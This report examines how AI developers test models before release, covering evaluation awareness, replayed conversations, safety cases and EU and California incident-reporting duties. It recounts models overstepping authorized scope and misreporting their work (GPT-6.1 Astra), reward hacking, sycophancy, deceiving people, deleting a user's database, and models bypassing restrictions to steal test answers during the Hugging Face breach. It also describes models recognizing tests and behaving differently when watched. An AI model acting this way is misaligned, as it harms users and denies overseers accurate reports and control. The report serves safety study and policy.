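OpenAI says its method can't measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. It describes the method as a complement to adversarial testing.

A larger sample would help with rare failures but not with new abilities. The replayed conversations come from people who were using an older model, and they asked for things that they thought it could do. If the new model can work alone for a day, users will give it jobs that appear nowhere in the old traffic. Williams and colleagues caution that their results are no evidence of robustness to a sudden change of this kind. (The Good-Turing estimate has the same weakness.)

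The simulation also covers only one reply at a time. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the estimates. But behavior like the new Bing's, which got worse as the chatbot's own messages accumulated, might not appear in a replay where an older, calmer model wrote all the earlier messages.

Agents are harder to replay because their actions change files and other systems, and letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another language model simulate the agent's tool responses. It tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which employees had used Codex. A judge model was given a real and a simulated session side by side and asked to pick the real one. At first, the judge picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulating model the original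 session, the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, this rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing.

Researchers outside the company don't have its private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. With WildChat, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still small enough for an outsider to notice a large change.

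### Tests that models recognize

In March 2024, Anthropic was testing whether Claude 3 Opus could find one sentence hidden in a large collection of documents. The sentence was about the best pizza toppings, and the documents were about subjects such as programming and startups. The model found it and added, without being asked whether it was in a test, that it suspected somebody had put the sentence there as a joke or to test whether it was paying attention. Alex Albert, who worked on prompts at Anthropic, described the exchange publicly.

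A remark like this is harmless in a memory test. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, matters more in tests of honesty or restraint, because the model may behave differently in real use.

Running more tests doesn't solve this problem, because it makes the measured rate more precise without bringing it closer to the rate in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and 1% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognizes 99% of tests, the measured rate will be about 1.1%. If it also mistakes 5% of real situations for tests, it will misbehave in about 9.6% of real situations.

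Williams and colleagues measured how well GPT-5.2 could distinguish tests from real use. They gave transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked it to classify each one. It classified 98.9 to 100% of the transcripts in every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from real traffic. It mostly relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py".

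A model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works. On problems from a mathematics competition, the copy classified 99.93% of transcripts as tests, but the model never reasoned explicitly that its alignment was under evaluation. The researchers therefore also searched its reasoning for what they call metagaming, meaning thoughts about the oversight process. Such thoughts appeared in 62% of runs on tests for scheming and 76% on tests for reward hacking, but in 0.12% of real conversations. A monitor that read the reasoning also rated their influence on the model's decisions as much greater in those tests than in real use.

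Replayed conversations largely avoid this problem. The copy classified 5.12% of them as tests, almost the same share as for real traffic. But a developer can replay only what users have already done. Testing whether a model would blackmail an engineer or sabotage its own shutdown requires invented situations, which models are more likely to recognize as tests, so the tests for the most serious behaviors are the hardest to trust.

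Evaluation awareness may also become harder to measure, because developers rely partly on a model's written reasoning to tell whether it has recognized a test. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly, skip key steps or learn to obscure their intent.

### What testing caught and what it missed

Tests sometimes stop a release. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), the company had planned to launch it in ChatGPT and Codex in October to do more complex tasks with less human help.

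*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the scope the user had authorized and one of whether it reported what it had done. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) calls this combination potentially dangerous, since an agent that oversteps its task and hides the fact is hard to correct.

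Both problems were well known by then, and OpenAI had a test for each and an earlier model's score to compare with. That was not true of several behaviors that got through:

| Behavior | Did the developer's tests measure it? | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's sycophancy, 2025 | No required test did | After release, within days |
| GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, 2025 | No | After release |
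| GPT-5.1's goblins, 2025 | No | After release, when users complained about its tone |
| Mythos 5's deception of real people, 2026 | Not in this form | In an outside test connected to the internet |
| GPT-6.1 Astra's overstepping and poor reporting, 2026 | Yes | Before release |

Developers sometimes find a behavior they had no test for, as Anthropic did with Claude's "spiritual bliss" conversations. But an impression is easy to overrule when no measurement supports it, and OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update despite its expert testers' unease.

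Nobody knows what share of problems testing catches, because developers may never mention faults they find and remove during training, while faults that reach millions of users usually become public. When a developer shelves a model because of test results, it also can't check those results against real use. OpenAI could compare its forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the model's behavior in real conversations, but it can't learn how often GPT-6.1 Astra, which it shelved, would have exceeded its instructions in ordinary use.

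## Release decisions that allow for unknown failures

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over two problems that it already knew how to measure. A developer also has to allow for problems it has no test for, and past surprises suggest an argument about how to do so:

1. Developers have regularly released systems with behaviors they had missed.
2. The causes of those behaviors persist.
3. Tests cover only part of what people will do with a system.
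4. Some of the behaviors that tests miss could cost more than precautions against them.
5. So the safety of a release should not depend on the developer having listed every way the system can fail.

The argument that release decisions should allow for unknown failures depends on what those failures would cost, because a company can reasonably ignore a failure that would cost less than preventing it. The argument doesn't require developers to wait for a complete list of possible failures, since they will never have one.

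The record provides good support for the claims about developers and causes. In 2025, OpenAI released models with sycophancy, calculator hacking and a fondness for goblins without having measured any of the three. Developers still train models on proxies and can't predict how far the effects of training will spread. As for tests, Sheahan wrote in early 2026 that "unknown unknowns" inevitably appear only in real use. That now looks too strong, since OpenAI's later method of replaying old conversations would have revealed calculator hacking before release. The second International AI Safety Report, which a panel chaired by Yoshua Bengio published in February 2026, makes the more moderate claim that a model's performance on tests before release doesn't reliably predict its usefulness or risk in the real world.

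### Objections to the argument

Most recorded surprises were mild, and developers fixed many of them quickly. OpenAI began to withdraw the sycophantic GPT-4o within days, and a language model rated about 79% of public complaints about AI agents as negligible or minor. This is a good reason not to treat every surprise as an emergency, but the total harm could still be large. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 surprises cost $10,000 each and the other costs $1 billion. The 999 together account for about 1% of the damage, and someone who has seen 500 surprises has a 61% chance of never having seen a $1 billion one.

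Most surprises were also new instances of known kinds. This objection narrows the conclusion, because a developer doesn't have to prepare for everything. But precautions against a known kind, such as keeping passwords away from an agent, are what the argument supports, since they work even if the developer hasn't thought of every trick.

It is risky to assume that tests will catch up with AI systems before new abilities arrive. Testing methods are improving and could close the gap in the tests, but the systems are changing too, and forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly they gain new abilities.

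Finally, delaying a release keeps the model from people who could have used it, and a less careful competitor may serve them instead. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. Waiting may also teach the developer nothing, because another million test conversations from the same source won't reveal a new use. These are strong objections to postponing a release until the developer feels certain, but much weaker objections to releasing the model gradually, which lets the developer learn from real use while few people depend on it.

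### Failures that cannot be undone

Past surprises were mild partly because people could repair the damage. The total harm from a repairable failure is roughly the harm per day times the number of days until somebody fixes it, so a fast fix greatly reduces the harm. But if an agent contributes to a death or publishes somebody's medical records, even an immediate fix can only prevent further cases.

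Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, apply this distinction to whole societies, separating permanent disasters from those that people could recover from, however severe. They also insist that evidence of severe disruption isn't evidence that a permanent catastrophe would follow. The recorded cases include nothing close to a permanent catastrophe, so the argument from irreversible failure rests mainly on what more capable agents might do. Almost any system could contribute to an irreversible harm somewhere, so that possibility alone can't be a reason to release nothing.

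The argument is more useful when applied to particular actions. When Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database, Lemkin got the data back only because there was a way to restore it. Whether a failure is reversible therefore depends partly on the setup, which the people in charge can change before they know what will go wrong. They can keep deleted files for a month, hold large payments for a day, and require a person's approval before an agent sends an email.

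### Precautions that don't need a list

Five common practices limit the harm from unforeseen behavior, and each has blind spots:

| Practice | Surprises it catches or limits | Surprises it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Failures common enough to appear among the first users | Rare failures, and those that need huge numbers of users or agents |
| Limits on access and permissions | Any harmful action that requires the missing permission | Harm through permitted actions, such as bad advice |
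| Monitoring after release | Failures that leave a trace somebody recognizes as bad | Failures that users like and monitors overlook |
| Rollback to an earlier version | Faults that are new in the latest version | Older faults, and harm already done |
| Incident reporting | Repeats of a failure, including at other companies | The first occurrence, and anything nobody recognizes or admits |

Staged release depends on the first users resembling the later ones and on the developer watching them closely. Suppose a fault occurs once in a million conversations, the developer notices it after 30 cases, and a repair takes two days. A service with a billion conversations a day would reach 30 cases in 43 minutes, then produce 2,000 more during the repair. If only 1% of that traffic goes to the new model, the developer needs three days to notice the fault, but the total is 50 cases instead of 2,030.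 A fault that occurs once in a billion conversations has a 13% chance of appearing in a two-week trial with 1% of the traffic.

Of the five, only limits on permissions can prevent the first occurrence of a failure nobody has imagined. They work only if the barrier holds, and it didn't in the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. OpenAI's models also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure in that breach, according to the company's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Limits also make an agent less useful, and users who find them annoying will be tempted to switch them off.

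Monitoring works only if a person or program can recognize the failure in time. It can require a lot of computation. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computation required. The response must also be quick. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI can stop the output of its research models within 35 seconds of an order. In 35 seconds, a thousand agents that each take one action per second would take 35,000 more actions.

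Rollback worked well for GPT-4o because OpenAI still had the previous version and controlled every copy. It would have worked less well for calculator hacking, which persisted through several releases. Developers also can't recall copies of a model that people have downloaded.

### Safety cases

These precautions need a justification that somebody else can check. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The aviation and nuclear power industries rely on safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as one way for AI developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

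A fragment of a safety case for a hypothetical coding agent might look like this:

- **Claim:** Letting 1,000 customers use this agent for 30 days will not permanently destroy any customer's live data.
- **Barrier:** The agent can't change live data. It has a login only for a copy, and testers rarely managed to reach the original through it.
- **Recovery:** If the agent did damage live data, staff could restore it. They have practiced this many times, and the agent has no access to the backups.
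- **Doubt:** The agent might find a password for the live database in a customer's old files. *Answer:* a program removes passwords from the files before each session.
- **Doubt:** Nobody might notice the damage until the backups expire. *Answer:* a program compares the live data with a backup every night, and the company keeps backups for 90 days.

Suppose 1% of attempts to reach the live data succeed and 2% of restorations fail. If these failures are independent, one attempt in 5,000 ends in permanent loss. If a stolen administrator's password would defeat both the barrier and the backups, the rate could be as high as one in 100. A reviewer should therefore spend more time looking for such shared weaknesses than checking the two percentages.

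The fragment allows for unknown doubts mostly by making no claim about what the agent will try to do. The backups protect the data whether the agent misreads an instruction, panics a user into a mistake or does something nobody has thought of. The claim also covers only one kind of harm, 1,000 customers and 30 days. A developer can use its own track record to allow for the remaining doubts. If three of a company's last 20 safety cases turned out to contain a serious mistake, nobody should be much more than 85% confident in the next one, however small the calculated risk.

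Critics object that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will find reasons to believe it. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has recommended that analysts instead look for ways a system is unsafe. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork.

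An AI company has similar reasons to believe in its product, and it also has a launch date to meet. The launch of the sycophantic GPT-4o suggests how a company can set doubts aside when results look good. It would help to have an independent reviewer look for flaws in the argument for release, particularly if the developer had to write down in advance which findings would stop it. This wouldn't remove the problem, because reviewers can share the developer's assumptions, but it would at least make those assumptions visible.

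OpenAI has become more ambitious about safety cases since the July incident. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

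### The comparison with medicine

People in medicine have long accepted that tests before approval will miss something. A side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 has only a 26% chance of appearing in a trial of 3,000 patients. Companies and regulators therefore keep collecting reports of side effects after approval, and can change the warnings or withdraw the drug.

The rules for medical devices treat surprises especially sensibly. Under British guidance in the NHS's *Post market surveillance of medical devices*, manufacturers must report an event that injured nobody if a recurrence could cause injury. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) requires individual reports of serious incidents, but expected side effects that the manufacturer has already documented and quantified are covered by trend reporting instead.

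The comparison with drug approval fails in several ways. A developer can change a model's system prompt or tools overnight, whereas a pill stays the same after approval. An agent can harm people who never used it, such as a software maintainer who has never heard of the company that runs it, while a drug's side effects mostly harm the person who took it. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, which a drug cannot do.

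Drug companies also need a regulator's approval before they can sell a drug, while AI developers generally don't need approval to release a model. But a developer that runs its own model can search millions of conversations for a problem, whereas drug regulators often have to wait for a doctor to suspect that a drug caused a patient's symptoms and report it.

### Duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply, and its chapter on safety is unusually explicit about surprises. Companies that sign it agree to:

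- include open-ended testing aimed at finding unexpected behaviors;
- monitor models after release, and give independent evaluators free access to them;
- keep a safety margin that allows for, among other things, how accurate similar assessments have been in the past;
- restrict, withdraw or recall a model if necessary when its risks are not acceptable;
- explain in writing why the risks are acceptable, and name the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold.

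The last duty comes close to requiring a safety case with an expiry condition, but the company doesn't need approval before selling the model. It must send its report to the EU's AI Office by the time it releases the model, and can sometimes deliver the full version up to 15 business days later.

The code also sets deadlines for a first report of a serious incident, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

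| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

No such deadline applies to a near miss, but the company may have to revise its written justification for the model after one. The regulator may therefore learn of a harmless surprise, but later than it would under the British guidance on medical devices.

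These duties became enforceable in 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that, from August 2, the European Commission could evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. The EU also postponed separate rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

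OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including how they had changed their safety practices and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter that urged the EU to develop its own ability to check what providers tell it, because the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations, a weakness much like the one critics see in safety cases.

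### Duties in California and other states

As of July 2025, only China and the EU required reports of incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California joined them that September. A California State Assembly analysis described the state's bill as taking "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

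The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model. They must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if it is "foreseeable and material" and could contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage. Unforeseen failures therefore fall mostly under a separate duty to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

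California defines four kinds of critical incident. Three require actual harm, such as injury from a loss of control. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during a test designed to produce that behavior. GPT-4o's sycophancy and GPT-5.1's calculator hacking would not have met any of these definitions.

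The Hugging Face breach may not have met these conditions either. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the breach under California's law and newer laws in New York and Illinois, which define critical incidents the same way. According to Arnold and Llerena, one could argue that the models deceived OpenAI, since they stole a test's answers after bypassing restrictions, but it isn't publicly known whether they tried to hide this. The test was meant to measure hacking ability, not to produce an attack on a real company, so the exemption for tests designed to elicit the behavior probably doesn't apply. The increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to meet, because the breach caused no injuries and limited financial loss.

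Arnold and Llerena object that officials would often need to see a report to know whether it was required. They propose requiring reports of the events that would most change the public's understanding of the risk, including unexpected behavior that has not yet hurt anyone. Such a rule would produce many trivial reports if it covered every minor oddity. To keep the burden low, they suggest letting companies report less urgent events periodically and in aggregate, and ending the requirement for types of event that people have come to understand, much as European medical device law does with known side effects.

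### OpenAI's changing framework

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company tests for severe risks and what safeguards those risks require. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025) added "Research Categories" for possible dangers that didn't yet meet the company's criteria for formal tracking, such as models that deliberately underperform or undermine safeguards. These categories allowed the company to include a possible danger before it had a good test for it, but they covered only dangers that someone had already thought of.

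In August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI said that the original version of the framework, written mostly in December 2023, was obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* adds that the company had paused its largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI overhauled the framework because of the breach and because, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, there was early evidence that an upcoming model might reach the framework's "Critical" level for hacking. OpenAI had therefore anticipated the dangerous ability in its list, but its controls did not account for what its models would do with that ability during a test.

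The newer safeguards depend less on predicting a particular behavior. OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, however it got there. Models used internally undergo alignment tests and close monitoring before any public release. The timing matters because the July breach happened before release, when a plan for staged public access would not yet have applied.

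OpenAI has also begun to disclose surprising behavior that no law clearly covers. The reports that came with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describe "unexpected or concerning" behavior, a much broader standard than California's, but reporting is voluntary and OpenAI decides which cases qualify.
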